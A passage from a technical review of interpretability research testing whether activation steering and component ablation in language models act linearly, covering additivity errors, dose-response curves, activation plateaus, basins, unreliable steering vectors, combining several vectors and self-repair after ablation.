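Doubling α would then double the effect (homogeneity), and adding two vectors together would produce the sum of their separate effects (additivity). A vector would also have the same effect on every input, because h does not appear on the right-hand side.

### Small changes

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez measured both kinds of error in a GPT-2-style model. Their prompt listed countries and capitals and ended with "The capital of Spain is". They added two directions, separately and together, to the last token's activation at layer 7, and recorded the change δ in the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, usually "Madrid" and "London". Their scaling error is the relative distance from a straight line fitted to the smallest changes. Their additivity error is

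|δ(u + v) − δ(u) − δ(v)| / (|δ(u)| + |δ(v)|),

whose numerator is the size of the interaction term. If u and v change the logit difference by 1 and 0.5 separately and by 1.8 together, the error is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

Both errors stayed mostly below 0.20 for small changes and grew for larger ones. This test covered one site, two directions and one prompt. At other sites, some measured effects closely matched the predictions from the gradient, and others departed strongly from them.

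Larger changes can also have nearly linear effects if they are made late in the network. For 20 pairs of countries, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez took the difference between the activations for prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is", and added it to the activations for the second prompt. At layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, where only one block remains, the gradient predicted the effect well at every strength tested. In early layers, the same kind of change hardly affected the answer.

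*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, subtracted a direction from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B near the end of its 80 layers and found that the effect was almost exactly proportional to the strength of the subtraction. At layer 77, the study's measure of one answer's lead changed by −0.437 at strength 1 and −0.891 at strength 2. At layer 79, the changes were −0.860 and −1.723. Few nonlinear steps remain after these layers, so the results are weak evidence about steering in the middle of a network, where researchers more often steer.

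### Dose-response curves

At larger strengths, the effect usually stops growing and then reverses. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie, and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers. As the strength increased, the score for most behaviours rose, peaked and then fell, while the answers became less and less coherent.

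Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found three patterns in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model. The model worked through 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, edit files or ask the user for help.

| Pattern | Steering vector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise, then collapse | Autonomy | Actions other than asking the user rose from 0.30 per task to 2.10 at α = 2. Above α = 5 the model made no tool calls at all |
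| Abrupt change | Eagerness to use tools | At α = 2, the share of tasks without any tool call rose from 38% to 58%. At α = 3, the model made 4.26 calls per task, compared with 1.34 without steering |
| Suppression only | Persistence, risk-taking | The model asked the user less often but did not significantly increase its other actions at any strength |

Tool use jumped at a strength where the added vector was almost 13 times the typical size of the residual stream, too large for any approximation based on small changes to apply. Yet 74% of those runs still contained tool calls, which Yap uses as a sign of coherence, and 88% of the calls were web searches.

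Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether a steering vector's effect is proportional to its strength α by comparing the same vectors in ordinary chat and in an agent that uses tools. If the effect were proportional to α in both settings, the ratio of the two effects would be the same at every strength. The ratio changed with strength in four of five combinations of model and steering vector. In all five, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 10.05 to 0.84 for one vector in Qwen2.5-7B.

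Shifting the dose-response curve sideways fitted the differences between the agent and chat versions better than stretching it vertically. The agent version of Gemma 3 12B reached half its maximum effect at 62% of the strength required for the chat version, whereas the agent version of Llama required about 21% more strength than its chat version. A shift alone did not fully explain the differences, because in three of the five cases its size depended on where along the curve Pinto measured it.

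These results show that behaviour doesn't change in proportion to α, but a nonlinear outcome measure can produce such curves even if the model's logits are linear in α. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and answering, and the logit for refusing minus the logit for answering starts at −4 and rises by 1 for each unit of α. The probability of refusal starts at 2% and rises to 12% at α = 2, 50% at α = 4 and 98% at α = 8. Doubling α from 2 to 4 makes the increase in probability almost five times as large, while doubling it again only doubles the increase. Even a fall in probability at high α is compatible with linear logits, since a token becomes less likely if a competing token's logit rises faster.

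Normalization is one source of nonlinearity. If h = (0, 10) and v = (1, 0), dividing h + αv by its length gives a first component of 0.10 at α = 1 and 0.20 at α = 2, which is nearly proportional. Doubling α from 10 to 20, however, raises it only from 0.71 to 0.89. The second component, which stands for everything else the model was representing, falls from almost 1 at α = 1 to 0.45 at α = 20. Pinto cites a proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues (2026) that layer normalization drives the logits towards a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt, which fits the loss of coherence.

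### Plateaus

Measuring the change in a late layer's activations avoids the saturation that affects probabilities. If the map to that layer were affine, the activations would move a distance exactly proportional to α, the coefficient on the added vector. In trained models, they often hardly move at first and then jump as α increases.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually changed the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The model's output changed little within certain regions and sharply at their boundaries. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary while hundreds or thousands of gates in the MLPs switched, so these regions are much larger than the polytopes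 of a ReLU network. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, describe the same pattern and point out that it raises questions about continuous features.

Plateaus are compatible with the small errors that Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez found, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, and on a plateau its slope is close to zero. Plateaus also become more pronounced as more layers separate the change from the measurement.

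A plateau might remove small amounts of interference before they build up, which would help a network that stores many features in overlapping directions. If later layers suppress interference but pass on real features, they should respond more readily to one feature's direction than to a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

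The researchers rotated activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping their length constant, until the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. They then repeated this with mixtures and fitted the rule that the plateau breaks when

w₁|a₁|ᵖ + w₂|a₂|ᵖ

reaches a fixed level, where a₁ and a₂ are the sizes of the change along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are weights. With p = 2, a mixture is as effective as a single direction once each is measured relative to its own threshold. An affine map would give p = 2 if its responses to the two directions were orthogonal. With a larger p, a mixture needs a bigger push.

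In Gemma 2 9B, directions for concepts such as wealth, gender and various languages gave an average p of 2.42. Directions from a sparse autoencoder gave 2.28, and random directions gave 2.03. The result for concept directions held in five other models, but the difference is small in practice. If each of two directions alone breaks the plateau at size 1, an equal mixture of them breaks it at 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is about 1.06 for p = 2.42. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true value of p is higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. They also acknowledge that plateaus might have another cause, such as general robustness learned in training.

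In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue that steering works by moving an activation from one stable region, or basin, to another. They found neighbouring basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

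If this account is right, the best strength should depend on how far each activation is from the next basin. The researchers tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing a strength for each token that placed it in the Chinese basin:

| Steering strength | Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Chinese tokens, other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at its original length | 59.2% | 58.6% |
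| Best single strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Strength that reaches the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen by checking the output | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming for the basin beat the best fixed strength by only one to three percentage points. Most of the improvement over the original vector came from choosing a better fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the basin method was still ten points below the best possible choice, so the basins account for only part of what determines the right strength.

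### Inputs that move the wrong way

If the map were affine, a vector v also couldn't raise a logit difference on one input and lower it on another. If it does both, the effect of v depends on h. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites earlier studies in which vectors with the intended average effect had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. Braun looked for the cause using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat.

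Each training pair consists of an activation with the behaviour and one without it, and the steering vector is the average of the differences across pairs. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. If one pair differs by (1, 3) and another by (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which resembles neither. Steering was also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering vector.

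Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates the model's representation of a behaviour. Badly written training prompts could also reduce agreement between pairs. However, Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that they gave vectors with different directions but similar success, and that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer with all of them. This suggests that the failures depend more on the behaviour than on the prompts. The evidence is correlational, though, and even a behaviour with a perfectly linear representation could respond unevenly to steering if later layers use that representation nonlinearly.

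Bas and Novak found no such predictor. Across 50 behaviours, steering success had a correlation of −0.045 with the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. The disagreement may come partly from this measure, which ignores the spread within each group. A difference of 2 between two averages separates the groups cleanly if each has a spread of 0.5, but hardly at all if each has a spread of 5.

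Steering along a direction may not change a behaviour even if the direction predicts it. In Yap's experiment, linear probes predicted risk-taking and eagerness to use tools almost equally well from the same layer (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). Adding the tool-use vector increased the model's actions, but adding the risk-taking vector did not.

### Several vectors at once

Adding several vectors together to change several behaviours at once often works badly. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, the vectors can differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 in one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, so the longest dominates the sum. Second, they can point partly in opposite directions. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so if both have length 1, their sum extends only 0.55 in the direction of each.

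Neither problem violates additivity. In a perfectly linear model, a vector that makes answers more concise could also make them less expert, and the sum would combine both effects exactly as predicted.

Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, rotates activations instead. It finds a small subspace that contains the directions for all the chosen behaviours and turns the part of the activation in that subspace towards a combined target. If the subspace consists of the first two coordinates and the target is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4, 12) becomes (5, 0, 12), and its length stays at 13. ORBIT changes activations only at tokens where they point away from at least one of the desired behaviours, and it can add a small extra push after the rotation.

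The table gives the average increase in the target behaviours for Llama 3.2 3B, on a scale from 0 to 10. The tones include "casual" and "cautious", and the traits include humour, empathy and deception.

| Behaviours at once | Tones, sum of vectors | Tones, ORBIT | Traits, sum of vectors | Traits, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.31 | 1.26 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.83 |

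Across three models, ORBIT scored higher than the sum of vectors in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved three tones at once. However, rotation may not explain the whole advantage, because ORBIT acts in every layer and adjusts to each token, whereas researchers usually add vectors in only a few layers. The falling scores for sums also don't measure additivity, because a vector could be weaker in a combination than on its own. The researchers chose a new strength for each combination, the largest that kept the answers coherent.

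In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a joint direction from characters who scored high on two personality measures, then looked for the weighted sum of the two measures' individual directions that came closest to it. For joint directions of length 1, the remainder had an average length of 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3 8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. A remainder of 0.38 leaves about 14% of the joint direction's squared length unexplained. For unrelated pairs of directions, the remainders were about twice as large.

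The single directions therefore account for most of each joint direction. Some of the rest may be noise, since each direction came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters. Gemma's lower figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because in half of its cases one of the two single directions received almost no weight. Zai and colleagues did not test whether the weighted sums change behaviour in the same way as the joint directions.

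Additivity can also fail between token positions. At α = 2, Yap's autonomy vector shifted the model's actions by 0.61 standard deviations when added only while the model processed the prompt, and by 0.02 when added only while it generated text. Adding it throughout shifted them by 1.01 (95% interval 0.60 to 1.43). The separate effects sum to 0.63, which is within that interval, so the effects could still be additive.

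### Removing components

Ablation, which removes a component to see what it does, is the same test with a particular vector. If a component adds c to the residual stream, removing it is the same as adding −c. If the map were affine, the effects of removing several components one at a time would sum to the effect of removing them together.

Normalization alone can keep the effects of separate removals from adding up. Suppose two attention heads each write (4, 0) to the residual stream and the rest of the model writes (0, 6). The stream is then (8, 6), and dividing it by its length gives a first output of 0.8. Removing one head leaves (4, 6) and lowers that output to 0.555, a loss of 0.245. Twice that loss is 0.49, but removing both heads lowers the output by the full 0.8. Removing either head shortens the stream, so the division shrinks the remaining head's contribution less.

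Later layers can also compensate for a missing component. For example, a main head might add 3 to the correct answer's logit, while a backup head adds 2 only when the main head is absent. The logit is 3 with both heads present. Removing only the main head lowers it by 1, removing only the backup doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 3. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that the main head matters little and the backup doesn't matter at all.

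Finlayson and colleagues cite several studies as evidence of such error correction, including *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) and work by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who call self-repair the "hydra effect". In their own experiments, Finlayson and colleagues inserted random vectors with the average and spread of real activations into Llama 3.1 8B, rather than removing components. The first layers after the insertion often shortened these vectors, although they lengthen real activations. Over further layers, the vectors' growth gradually approached the normal rate. The researchers interpret this as the model moving the vectors back towards its usual range, but a normal growth rate doesn't show that the model recovered any particular information.

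Removing components one at a time looks less harmful than removing them together if the remaining components compensate for each loss. Redundancy has the same effect, even if the remaining components don't change what they do. Balogh found that replacing MLP blocks together did far more damage than replacing them one at a time. Either explanation fits this result, and errors that built up from block to block could also have contributed. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to record how the remaining components' outputs change after each removal.
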